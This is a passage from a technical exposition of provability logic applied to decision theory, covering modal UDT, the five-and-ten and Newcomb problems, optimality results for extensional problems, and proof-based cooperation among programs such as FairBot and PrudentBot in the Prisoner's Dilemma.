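The first describes the program that returns 1 if PA proves that it returns 1, and the solution ⊤ means that the program returns 1. The second describes Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

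Uniqueness also covers sentences of arithmetic, as *A primer on provability logic* notes, so it applies to "A() = 5" even though that sentence is a long statement about a computation and looks nothing like □⊥. If PA can prove from an agent's code that "A() = 5" satisfies one of these equations, it also proves that the sentence is equivalent to the equation's solution.

### A chain of worlds

One can find the solutions with a simple model whose worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The worlds accessible from each world are those with lower numbers, and □A is true at a world if A is true at every world accessible from it.

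World 0 sees nothing, so every boxed formula is true there, including □⊥. World 0 represents the false supposition that PA is inconsistent. World 1 sees only world 0, so □⊥ is false at world 1 because ⊥ is false at world 0, and □□⊥ is true at world 1 because □⊥ is true at world 0. In general, ⊥ preceded by n boxes is true at worlds 0 to n − 1 and false from world n on.

On this chain, Löb's axiom is ordinary induction. Suppose that at every world below n, A is true whenever it is true at all lower worlds. Then A is true at world 0, hence at world 1, and so on for every world below n.

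For a formula without letters, the chain answers two questions:

- PA proves the formula if and only if it is true at every world.
- The formula is true if and only if it is true at all worlds from some number on. The values stop changing once the world's number reaches the greatest depth to which boxes are nested in the formula.

The second rule assumes that PA is sound. If it is, then PA is consistent, does not prove its own inconsistency, and so on, so the suppositions that the numbered worlds represent are all false, and each is eventually discarded.

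The chain also explains the fixed-point theorem. If every p in F(p) is under a box, the value of F(p) at a world depends only on the values of p at lower worlds. We can therefore calculate p at world 0, use that to calculate p at world 1, and continue upwards. For p ↔ □¬p, p is true at world 0 and false at every higher world, just like □⊥.

The same calculation works for theories slightly stronger than PA. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines PA+1 as PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 as PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+1 proves B exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → B, so the calculation for PA+1 can leave out world 0. PA+n proves a formula without letters if the formula is true at world n and every world above it.

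### Decision problems and decision theories as formulas

Barasz and colleagues had used the provability logic GL to calculate how programs that can read each other's code play the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017) applied GL to updateless decision theory. The forum dates this post to 2017, but other posts were already building on it in November 2014. Fallenstein then used the approach to define decision problems and decision theories in general.

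Suppose there are m actions and n outcomes, with the outcomes ranked from best to worst. An agent is a list of formulas A₁, ..., Aₘ, where Aᵢ means "the agent takes action i" and GL proves that exactly one of them is true. The actual outcome has a similar list U₁, ..., Uₙ, with U₁ for the best outcome. Two further definitions connect the lists:

- A modal decision problem is a list of formulas P₁(a₁, ..., aₘ), ..., Pₙ(a₁, ..., aₘ) with slots for an agent's actions. It determines the outcome from what the agent does.
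- A modal decision theory is a list T₁(u₁, ..., uₙ), ..., Tₘ(u₁, ..., uₙ) with slots for the outcomes. It determines the action, and every slot in it must be under a box.

The treatment of slots differs because the programs can do different things. A world program can run the agent and use the result, so its formulas may mention actions outside a box. The agent does not run the world, so it can only use facts about what PA proves.

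Substituting the problem's formulas into the decision theory places every mention of an action under a box. The fixed-point theorem then guarantees a solution, so any modal decision theory takes a definite action in any modal decision problem.

Modal UDT is the decision theory that corresponds to the following procedure:

1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome, go through the actions in a fixed order. If PA proves "if I take this action, this outcome occurs", take the action and stop.
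3. If no action provably leads to any outcome, take a default action.

Slepnev's original version collects all provable implications, then picks one with the best outcome, which leads to the same choice if ties go to the earlier action.

With two actions and two outcomes, the procedure asks up to four questions, in this order: q₁ = □(a₁ → u₁), q₂ = □(a₂ → u₁), q₃ = □(a₁ → u₂) and q₄ = □(a₂ → u₂). If action 1 is the default, its formula is

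a₁ ↔ q₁ or (not q₂, and either q₃ or not q₄).

Action 2 has the negation of this formula. Larger problems need longer formulas, but one writes them down in the same way.

### The five-and-ten problem

Let F be the sentence "the agent takes 5". The agent takes one bill or the other, so ¬F means it takes 10. The formula for the better outcome, getting 10 dollars, is ¬F, and the formula for the worse one is F. Suppose the agent first checks the action of taking 5, which seems the more dangerous order.

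1. The first question is whether PA proves "if I take 5, I get 10", or □(F → ¬F). Since F → ¬F is false only when F is true, it is equivalent to ¬F. The question is therefore □¬F, whether PA proves that the agent does not take 5.
2. If so, the agent takes 5.
3. If not, the next question is whether PA proves "if I take 10, I get 10", or □(¬F → ¬F). The answer is always yes, so the agent takes 10.

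The agent never reaches the worse outcome or the default, and the whole procedure reduces to F ↔ □¬F. The chain gives the solution:

| World | □¬F | F | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true, because world 0 sees no worlds | true | 5 |
| 1 | false, because F is true at world 0 | false | 10 |
| 2 | false, for the same reason | false | 10 |
| 3 and above | false, for the same reason | false | 10 |

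F is true at world 0 only, so F is equivalent to □⊥. The agent takes 5 if PA is inconsistent and 10 if PA is consistent. PA is consistent, so the agent takes 10.

One can check the solution without the chain by substituting □⊥ for F, which gives □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. The left-to-right direction holds by explosion, and the right-to-left direction is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

PA can't prove that the agent takes 10, because ¬F is false at world 0. PA+1 ignores that world and can prove it.

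If the agent considers taking 10 first, it starts by checking whether PA proves "if I take 10, I get 10". The agent takes 10 at every world, so PA proves that it takes 10. PA therefore proves the spurious implication "if I take 5, I get 10", but the agent has already stopped searching. The order of the actions affects whether PA proves which action the agent takes, but the agent takes 10 either way.

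The same calculation shows what goes wrong with Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which differs from the previous design by one negation sign and returns 5 if it can prove that 5 pays more. In this environment, PA can prove that comparison only if it proves that the agent doesn't take 10 or is inconsistent, so the agent's equation reduces to F ↔ □F. At world 0, □F is true, so F is true. F is therefore also true at world 1 and, by the same reasoning, at every later world. The solution is ⊤, and the agent takes 5.

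### How the search replaces the chicken rule

Modal UDT has no chicken rule in its code. In the discussion of his post, Slepnev said that the rule had disappeared and that he no longer remembered why the earlier agent had needed it. A reader pointed out that the earlier agent looked for only one utility for each action. Modal UDT starts by checking every action for the best outcome, which has much the same effect as the rule.

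Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take action i. By explosion, PA also proves that if the agent takes action i, it gets the best outcome. The agent therefore finds a proof of such an implication in the first round, either for action i or for an action earlier in the order, and takes that action. If PA is sound, the implication is true, so the agent gets the best outcome.

Spurious implications may therefore exist, as when the agent checks 10 first, but they are harmless. Either the agent gets the best outcome, or PA refutes none of its actions. In the second case, PA does not prove two different outcomes for the same action, because that would refute the action.

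The four outcomes of Newcomb's problem, from best to worst, pay 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0 dollars. The first and last never occur, because the predictor and the player both run the agent's code, so each has the formula ⊥. Let O mean "the agent takes only the opaque box". Then the 1,000,000 dollar outcome has the formula O, and the 1,000 dollar outcome has the formula ¬O. The calculation assumes that the agent checks one-boxing first.

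1. Does PA prove O → ⊥? This amounts to □¬O. If so, take one box.
2. Does PA prove ¬O → ⊥? This amounts to □O. If so, take both boxes.
3. Does PA prove O → O, that one-boxing yields 1,000,000? It always does, so take one box.

| World | □¬O | □O | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | one box |
| 1 | false | true | both boxes |
| 2 | false | false | one box |
| 3 and above | false | false | one box |

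The agent takes one box and gets 1,000,000 dollars. The questions about the impossible outcome work exactly like an explicit chicken rule, and so does Benson-Tilsen's symbol ∞. Each action occurs at some low world, so no action is refuted at the worlds above.

The twin Prisoner's Dilemma leads to the same table. Of the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, identical programs can't get 3 or 0, and the formulas for 2 and 1 are "cooperate" and "defect". With O standing for "cooperate", every line of the calculation stays the same, so the agent cooperates.

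Because the agent takes both boxes at world 1, even PA+1 can't prove that it takes only one, though PA+2 can. With more actions, the agent becomes harder to predict. If the best outcome is impossible, the agent takes the first action at world 0, the second at world 1, and so on until it has used them all. With 102 actions, it takes the 101st at world 100 and the 102nd at world 101. Both worlds are possible under PA+100, so PA+100 can't determine the agent's action. This agrees with the title of *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*. A commenter on it thought one could prove that if PA+m is inconsistent, a decision theory has at most m + 1 possible actions. On the chain, PA+m is inconsistent only at worlds 0 to m, and the agent takes one action at each.

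### The version from February 2012

*Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* had replaced programs with formulas more than two years before modal UDT, but it used the full language of PA. Its world function U returns a pair of payoffs, one for each of two players. The agent function takes two inputs, the code number of U and a label for the player whose move it is choosing, and returns C or D. The Diagonal Lemma lets its definition refer to itself. The agent follows these rules in order:

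1. If PA proves that it will make one of the two moves, it makes the other.
2. If there are numbers a and b, with a greater than b, such that PA proves that C yields a and D yields b, it chooses C.
3. Otherwise, it chooses D.

The post shows that the first rule never takes effect if PA+1 is consistent. This requires slightly more than the consistency of PA because the rule makes two checks in sequence. If PA proved the sentence that triggers the first check, it could verify this and prove that the agent makes the other move, so PA would be inconsistent. But the agent reaches the second check only if the first finds no proof, and PA can't generally show that a proof does not exist. PA+1 can rule out the proof here because it assumes that PA is consistent, so the contradiction appears in PA+1.

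When C and D have fixed payoffs, the agent chooses C exactly when C has the higher payoff. It cooperates with itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also chooses correctly if the labels are swapped, but this needed a separate argument because the agent chooses C only on the basis of a proof and D by default. This result was first a conjecture, and a proof was added later.

Much of the added work was showing that whenever one payoff is greater than another, PA can prove it. This includes payoffs that are fractions, which PA has to represent with natural numbers. The argument also needed a law relating the box to "for every x": if PA proves that every number has a property, then for each particular number, PA proves that it has the property.

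Modal UDT avoids this because its problems have a fixed, finite list of outcomes, and their formulas contain no variables for numbers. The outcomes are only ranked, so raising the better payoff from 10 dollars to a million doesn't change the calculation. But GL, unlike the language of PA, can't describe a world with infinitely many possible payoffs.

### Proof length and running time

□A is true if A has a proof of any length, even one too long for anyone to write down. Modal UDT therefore corresponds to a program with a halting oracle, and an ordinary program that searches for proofs up to a length limit can behave differently.

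In the five-and-ten problem, such a program also takes 10. If PA is sound, the program finds no proof that taking 5 yields 10, and it soon finds the short proof that taking 10 does. The program halts, so PA proves that it takes 10. The modal solution implies that PA can't prove this, which is false for the ordinary program. The modal calculation also does not show when a program fails because its limit is too low.

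Barasz and colleagues defend the simplification on the grounds that proofs about programs that call each other are untidy, because they depend on delicate bounds such as limits on proof length. They expect their theorems to hold for ordinary programs with suitable limits, because Löb's theorem has bounded versions. Those limits have to be found separately, since GL has no notation for them. For the same reason, GL can't express Garrabrant's conjecture about proof length.

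The calculation is feasible because the formulas in these decision problems are usually short. Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Two researchers who cowrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* also wrote a program that checked the paper's results. In February 2015, Fallenstein and Soares extended the program to modal UDT and ran it on a version of Newcomb's problem. Its answer contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard, and when they rechecked the proof, they found a mistake.

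## Testing whether the choice is the best available

Modal UDT takes the 10 dollars, takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its twin, but these results don't show that it chooses well in general. A natural test is to replace it with other agents and see whether any of them does better in the same problem. The test has to restrict the problems, because anyone can write one that favours a particular design. Suppose an agent always picks the option whose description comes first alphabetically. It beats every rival in a problem that pays 1,000 dollars to agents of that design and nothing to anyone else, but this isn't evidence that alphabetical order is a good way to choose.

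### Extensional problems

The usual restriction is to extensional problems, in which the outcome depends only on the action taken, not on how the agent arrived at it. In provability logic, let a stand for the list of formulas that describes one agent's action, and b for the list that describes another's. A modal decision problem P is provably extensional if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where a double arrow between two lists means that they agree entry by entry. In other words, two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. A program can check whether a given problem meets this condition.

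The formula makes an informal idea of fairness precise. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that "no decision theory is safe" if somebody punishes agents for using a specific decision procedure, so they judge theories by fair problems, which reward and punish agents only for their actions. They count Newcomb's problem as fair, and Slepnev's model of it is provably extensional because its formulas mention the agent's action only outside boxes. Whenever a problem's formulas meet this restriction, the condition is a tautology of propositional logic.

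The condition can fail when a problem mentions the agent under a box. Suppose a problem gives a reward only if PA proves that the agent takes action 1. One agent always takes action 1. Another takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. Since PA is consistent, both take action 1, but PA can prove this only about the first agent, so only the first agent gets the reward.

### Evil problems

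Extensional problems can still put a particular theory at a disadvantage. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, by the LessWrong user drnickbone, gives an example for Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of functional decision theory. A predictor announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem and has filled the boxes as in Newcomb's problem, but based on the simulated agent's choice. A TDT agent proves that its choice matches the simulated one, so it takes one box and gets 1,000,000. A causal agent takes both boxes and gets 1,001,000. The problem is extensional because the boxes have the same contents for both agents and the payoff depends only on which boxes they take.

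In January 2015, Fallenstein turned this argument into a theorem about every modal decision theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes. The "evil" problem for T gives the best outcome to any agent that acts differently from T, and the second-best outcome to any agent that acts as T does. The difficulty is that T's action in the problem depends on the problem, which in turn depends on T's action. The fixed-point theorem resolves this:

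1. Let F₁(a, b) be the formula "a and b differ", and F₂(a, b) the formula "a and b agree". Any further outcomes have the formula ⊥.
2. Find a list of formulas B without letters such that GL proves Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(F(B, B)) for each action i.
3. Define the evil problem as P(a) = F(a, B).

By step 2, B describes what T does in P. T therefore agrees with B and gets the second-best outcome. P mentions the actual agent's action only outside boxes, so P is provably extensional.

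In modal UDT's own evil problem, an agent gets the best outcome only if it acts differently from modal UDT. Modal UDT can't act differently from itself, so when it faces the two-action version, the formula for the best outcome is ⊥. It therefore runs the same proof searches as in Newcomb's problem, takes action 1 as it does there, and gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that always takes action 2, without any reasoning, gets the best one.

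Acting at random doesn't remove the difficulty. In another of drnickbone's problems, the predictor works out how likely a simulated TDT agent is to take each of ten boxes. It puts a prize in the least likely box, or in the lowest-numbered one if there is a tie. A TDT agent then has at most a 10 per cent chance of getting the prize, whereas a different agent that can work out the same probabilities can be certain of getting it.

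### The optimality theorem

In modal UDT's evil problem, each action has a definite outcome, but PA can't prove which action has the better one. A simpler problem has the same feature. Action 1 leads to the better outcome if PA is consistent, and action 2 leads to it if PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so action 1 is best, but modal UDT takes action 2. PA doesn't prove that either action leads to the better outcome, so the agent searches for a proof that an action leads to the worse one. It finds a proof of "if I take action 2, I get the worse outcome" and takes action 2. If the agent instead searches for proofs in PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, it quickly proves that action 1 leads to the better outcome and takes it.

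Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA plus φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get in that problem. Kenny Easwaran, Soares and Fallenstein had already proved a version for searches with a length limit. The calculation stays within GL, because PA plus φ proves a sentence S exactly when PA proves φ → S.

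For each action i, let f(i) be the outcome for the constant agent that always takes i. The sentence φ lists the outcome that each of these agents gets. Because the problem is extensional, any agent that takes action i also gets f(i), so no agent can do better than the best of these outcomes. Call that outcome j\*, and let i\* be the first action in the agent's search order that leads to it.

The first half of the proof shows that the agent can find the right implication:

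1. Suppose the agent takes i\*. Its action then agrees with that of the constant agent for i\*.
2. GL proves that the problem is extensional, so the two agents get the same outcome.
3. By φ, that outcome is j\*.

PA plus φ can carry out these steps, so it proves "if I take i\*, I get j\*". The search stops at this proof unless it stopped earlier.

The second half shows that it has not:

1. Suppose the search ended earlier, with a proof that some action i′ leads to an outcome j′. The agent then takes i′.
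2. PA is sound and φ is true, so the proved implication is true, and the agent gets j′.
3. The search goes from the best outcome to the worst, so j′ is either better than j\* or equal to it.
4. If it were better, the agent would have beaten the best outcome any agent can get.
5. If it were equal, i′ would be an earlier action that leads to j\*, but i\* is the first such action.

The agent therefore takes i\* and gets j\*.

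This version of the theorem has an obvious weakness, because φ is a complete table of what each action yields, and whoever supplies it has already solved the problem. The theorem shows that modal UDT uses the table well, but not that it would choose well without one.

### Consistency axioms are enough

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* largely removes this weakness. It begins with a reader's suggestion to compare modal UDT with one rival theory T at a time. If the agent's proof system can prove which action T takes in an extensional problem and which outcome T gets, it can also prove "if I take T's action, I get T's outcome". Modal UDT either stops at this implication or has already stopped at one whose outcome is at least as good, so it does no worse than T.

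Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that no problem needs its own axiom. On the previous section's chain of worlds, a true formula φ without letters holds from some world n on, so PA+n proves it. PA+n amounts to PA plus the single axiom ¬□…□⊥ with n boxes. Every provably extensional problem therefore has a number n such that modal UDT gets the best outcome if it uses PA+n or any later theory in the series. These axioms contain nothing about payoffs, but somebody still has to choose a large enough n. Comments on the post add that the fact about formulas without letters already appears in the logician George Boolos's work, and that the result should also hold for a version of modal UDT that uses the chicken rule.

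The theorem doesn't contradict the evil problems, because it lets n depend on the problem, whereas each evil problem is built for an agent whose n is already fixed. For example, PA+2 proves that the PA version of modal UDT takes action 1 in its evil problem, so modal UDT with PA+2 can take action 2 there and get the best outcome. But every version, including the one with PA+2, has an evil problem of its own that requires a stronger theory, so no single n is large enough for every problem.

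### Predictors that rely on proofs

The theorem covers problems that run the agent. A predictor might instead try to prove what the agent will do, and two very simple problems show that the guarantee then fails. In the first, a good outcome occurs if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and a bad outcome occurs otherwise. The second is the same with action 2. A constant agent can get the good outcome in either problem, but no modal decision theory gets it in both:

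1. At world 0, every boxed formula is true. A modal decision theory can mention outcomes only under boxes, so at world 0 it takes the same action in both problems.
2. To succeed in the first problem, it must provably take action 1, which means taking action 1 at every world, including world 0.
3. To succeed in the second, it must take action 2 at every world, including world 0.

The argument above still applies if the predictor uses PA+100, with world 100 in place of world 0. PA+100 ignores the worlds below 100, so at every world up to 100 its predictions hold trivially and both problems give the good outcome. The agent therefore cannot tell the problems apart when it reaches world 100, and it takes the same action there in both. This contradicts a commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, who thought that an agent could succeed in both problems by doing one thing if its proof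 search succeeded and another if it failed. The commenter conjectured that, with N actions and a predictor that uses PA+M, some theory succeeds in all N such problems exactly when M is at least N − 1.

The result depends on modal decision theories being unable to read a problem's source code. An ordinary program with access to the code could check which of the two texts it had and return the matching constant. GL can express what is provable about a formula, but not how the formula is written.

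In another example, the implicit chicken rule itself misleads the agent. Action 2 always leads to a middling outcome. Action 1 leads to the worst outcome if PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, and to the best outcome otherwise. A constant agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome. Modal UDT with PA takes action 1 only at world 0, where every boxed formula is true, including "PA proves that I don't take action 1". PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome, and the agent takes action 2. With PA+1 it takes action 1, but a similar problem can be built for each stronger theory.

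### When PA+100 fails as a predictor

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that a predictor can fail even when its theory is much stronger than the agent's. The agent in this case is "escalating" modal UDT, which adds a further consistency axiom each time a proof search fails, so its later searches can prove that the earlier ones failed.

The conjecture concerned payoffs that are a simple function of the agent's action and of what PA+100 proves about that action, for an agent that makes fewer than 100 searches. It had two parts. PA+100 should predict the agent correctly, and the agent should take the action that is best on the assumption that the prediction is correct. Both parts are false, and two actions are enough to show it:

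| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes 1, PA+100 proves it takes 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes 1, PA+100 doesn't prove it takes 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent takes 2 | 5 | 5 |

In the first problem, a proof that action 1 yields 10 would make the agent take action 1. PA+100 would then have to prove, wrongly, that the agent takes action 2. A sound theory allows no such proof, so the agent's search fails and it takes action 2. PA+100 can't prove this and makes no prediction, because it can't rule out world 100. In that world, PA+100 appears to prove everything, including "the agent takes action 2", so action 1 yields 10, the agent's first search succeeds, and it takes action 1.

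In the second problem, the agent would have to prove that if it takes action 1, PA+100 doesn't prove that it takes action 2. Its theory can't prove that PA+100 is consistent, and an inconsistent PA+100 would prove everything, so this search also fails. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. This time PA+100 predicts it correctly. An agent that always takes action 1 gets 10, so modal UDT can do worse than a constant agent even when the predictor is right about both.

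The post suggests a predictor that uses PA plus all true sentences up to some level of logical complexity. No mechanical procedure could list the axioms of such a theory.

### Is extensional the same as fair?

Extensionality is a good standard because it excludes problems that just check which theory an agent uses, includes Newcomb's problem, and is precise enough to prove theorems about. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped that a general-purpose theory might match or beat every rival in fair problems, if someone could make fairness precise. They had found no intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory loses. But if "fair" means extensional, the evil problems show that no modal decision theory can match or beat every rival.

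*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) extends the argument beyond provability logic. For any decision theory XDT, it considers an agent that may take only one of two boxes, a transparent one holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque one. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and holds 2,000 dollars otherwise. If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers get 1,000 dollars, while an agent that takes the opaque box gets 2,000. If XDT recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while an agent that takes the transparent box gets 1,000. If XDT permits both, the opaque box is empty, so an agent that is sure to take the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of XDT.

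This problem seems fair, since the organiser can set it up without knowing who will play and only needs to compute what XDT permits. Causal theorists sometimes argue that one-boxers get richer in Newcomb's problem because the predictor gives them better options. That argument fails here because every agent faces the same boxes with the same contents.

One response is that the agents still face different problems because they have different beliefs. An XDT agent that knows its own theory reasons that if it takes the opaque box, XDT permits this and the box is empty. Another agent has no reason to conclude this. Skalse finds the response plausible but points out that it would also prevent anyone from using Newcomb's problem to compare causal and evidential agents, because those who know their own theories have different beliefs there too.

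A related defence is to judge an agent by whether it would do better if it acted differently, rather than by whether another agent would do better. If XDT recommended the opaque box, that box would be empty, so XDT seems right to recommend the transparent one. Similarly, modal UDT would still get the second-best outcome in its evil problem if it returned the other action, because the problem would compare that action with itself. But this standard relies on counterfactuals about the agent's own output, which the framework was supposed to explain. If PA supplies those counterfactuals, modal UDT also counts as choosing well when the implicit chicken rule makes it avoid action 1, even though an agent that always returned action 1 would have got the best outcome.

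Extensionality may also exclude too much. A predictor that reasons about people without running an exact copy of them seems at least as realistic as one that simulates them perfectly, and nobody would call it unfair for that reason alone. drnickbone asked whether agents are more likely to meet Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma than problems built to defeat their own theory. If so, the evil problems matter less in practice than the failures with proof-based predictors. Extensionality therefore seems more useful for stating what a theorem covers than for deciding which failures to excuse.

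### Applying the tests

To test a proposed agent on a given problem, one can take these steps in order:

1. Write the problem as formulas and check whether GL proves that it is extensional.
2. If it is, find the outcome of each constant agent. The best of these is the best outcome available to any agent.
3. Calculate the proposed agent's action and compare its outcome with that benchmark.
4. If the agent falls short, repeat the calculation with PA+1, PA+2 and so on. Modal UDT eventually reaches the benchmark, so its failure was a lack of axioms. Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten agent still takes 5 dollars with every theory in the series, so the fault is in its design.
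5. Check whether someone built the problem from the agent's own decision theory. If so, failure is no reason to prefer a rival, because the rival has an evil problem too.
6. If the problem is not extensional, don't rely on the benchmark from step 2. A constant agent may succeed only because its action is easy to prove. Compare agents over several such problems, since success in one can make success in another impossible.

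## When others predict or reason about the agent

Every modal decision theory fails at least one of two simple problems in which a predictor searches for proofs about the agent. Opponents in a game can search for proofs too. The best-studied case is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before it moves. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

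*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player can do better by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Two programs that always defect form one. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described another, in which both players submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 2.

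Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot and object that its cooperation is brittle, because two CliqueBots defect against each other if their source code differs even slightly. A program could instead run its opponent's program to see what it does, but two programs that both do this simulate each other forever.

### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if PA proves that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look possible. Slepnev was the first to prove that they cooperate. The proof works even if the two programs have different code. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

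1. From the code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. PA therefore proves that if □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so PA proves that □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
4. Combining these steps, PA proves that if "A and B" is provable, then A and B.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A and B.

Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so it cooperates. The outcome depends on which move requires a proof. If each program instead defects when it proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, the same derivation shows that both defect.

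Barasz and colleagues claim that this kind of cooperation is *robust* and *unexploitable*. Robust means that the two programs don't need the same source code. FairBots can cooperate even when their theories contradict each other, as when one searches for proofs in PA+1 and the other in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. An agent is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot has this property if PA is sound, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent does.

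### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a mistake and compare it to the case of a woman with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus "cooperated" by staying mild, when it could have mutated and put her in hospital for a small chance of causing a wider outbreak, but nobody thinks she should return the favor by infecting her friends.

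PrudentBot cooperates only if it proves in PA that its opponent cooperates with it and proves in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | both cooperate | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| PrudentBot | only PrudentBot defects | both defect | both cooperate | both cooperate |

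CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot passes it, and the rest of the match then reduces to the loop between two FairBots:

1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates.
2. PA can't prove that this proof is missing, since an inconsistent PA would prove everything. PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent, so it can.
3. PA can check the PA+1 proof. It therefore proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot.
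4. FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that PrudentBot does, so by Löb's theorem both cooperate.

If PrudentBot ran both tests in PA, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

An agent needs some test like the one against DefectBot, even if it looks arbitrary, to distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. Suppose an agent considers only what PA proves about the opponent's move against the agent itself. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. PA likewise proves that CooperateBot cooperates with the agent, so the agent can't tell the two apart and cooperates with both.

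PrudentBot isn't the best possible program in any simple sense. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently against some modal opponent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues also describe a series of slower FairBots that search in PA+K and also require PA+K to be consistent before they cooperate. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with these programs once K is large enough, because it can't prove that they will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet TrollBot by chance, but they don't turn this into a formal standard.

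### Proofs of limited length

FairBot needs a halting oracle. A runnable version would check all proofs of at most k symbols. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls this version DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". One might expect two DupocBots to defect against each other, because proving cooperation seems to require infinitely many layers of proofs about each other's proofs, and k symbols can hold only a few.

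Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to proofs under a single fixed length limit. For any sentence S and any particular k, PA proves "if S has a proof of at most k symbols, then S". If S has such a proof, PA proves S. If it has none, PA refutes the premise by a finite check of the candidate proofs. A version of Löb's theorem for a fixed k would therefore make every sentence provable, including 0 = 1.

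Andrew Critch's version concerns a family of sentences p(k), one for each limit k. Suppose there is a single proof that, for every k above some point, if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true. Then, by the theorem, a single proof also establishes p(k) for every sufficiently large k. This avoids the previous problem because one proof has to cover all the limits at once. For example, a single proof that no proof of any length reaches a contradiction would be a proof of consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

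For DupocBot, let p(k) be "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". The program's code provides the premise for all k at once, so the theorem applies. Substituting a particular k into the general proof gives the proof for that k. Writing k takes only about log k symbols, so the proof grows much more slowly than the limit. For large k, the proof fits within the limit, and both programs find it and cooperate. If k is too small for any suitable proof, they defect.

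Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues settle this for a concrete theory, PA with two added symbols for the moves. The two symbols play the same role in the theory, so exchanging them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Exchanging them in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot. Therefore, the two programs make opposite moves when they play each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so for every k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

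They also checked their results in the proof assistant Lean. Language models wrote most of the code, which is about 159,000 lines long, but Lean checks every theorem.

Some matches remain unsettled because it can take a long proof to show that a search failed. Suppose that whenever a search through proofs of up to k symbols failed, a proof of at most k symbols could establish what the program then does. Now take a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

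1. If the program found the proof, it would cooperate, and the theory would have proved a falsehood. In a sound theory, the search therefore fails.
2. The program then defects.
3. By the supposition, a proof of at most k symbols establishes that it defects.
4. The search would have found that proof, which contradicts step 1.

So proving that a search fails can take more than k symbols. This matters when DupocBot meets a program that uses a search of the same length to check whether its opponent is CupodBot. The program defects if the search succeeds and cooperates otherwise. The search fails against DupocBot, so the program cooperates. DupocBot can cooperate in return only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols, and that proof depends on the other search having failed. Duclaux and colleagues show that if such a proof existed, the theory could also prove in about n symbols that it contains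 no contradiction of length n or less. As far as they know, whether it can is an open question. PrudentBot avoids this difficulty by moving to PA+1, but a program with a length limit can only raise its limit.

### Payor's lemma

Critch's post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) reaches cooperation by a shorter route, using a lemma by James Payor. The lemma states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. The proof is as follows:

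1. A conditional with a true conclusion is true, so x implies "□x → x".
2. By the first two facts about the box, □x therefore implies □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, □(□x → x) implies x. So □x implies x.
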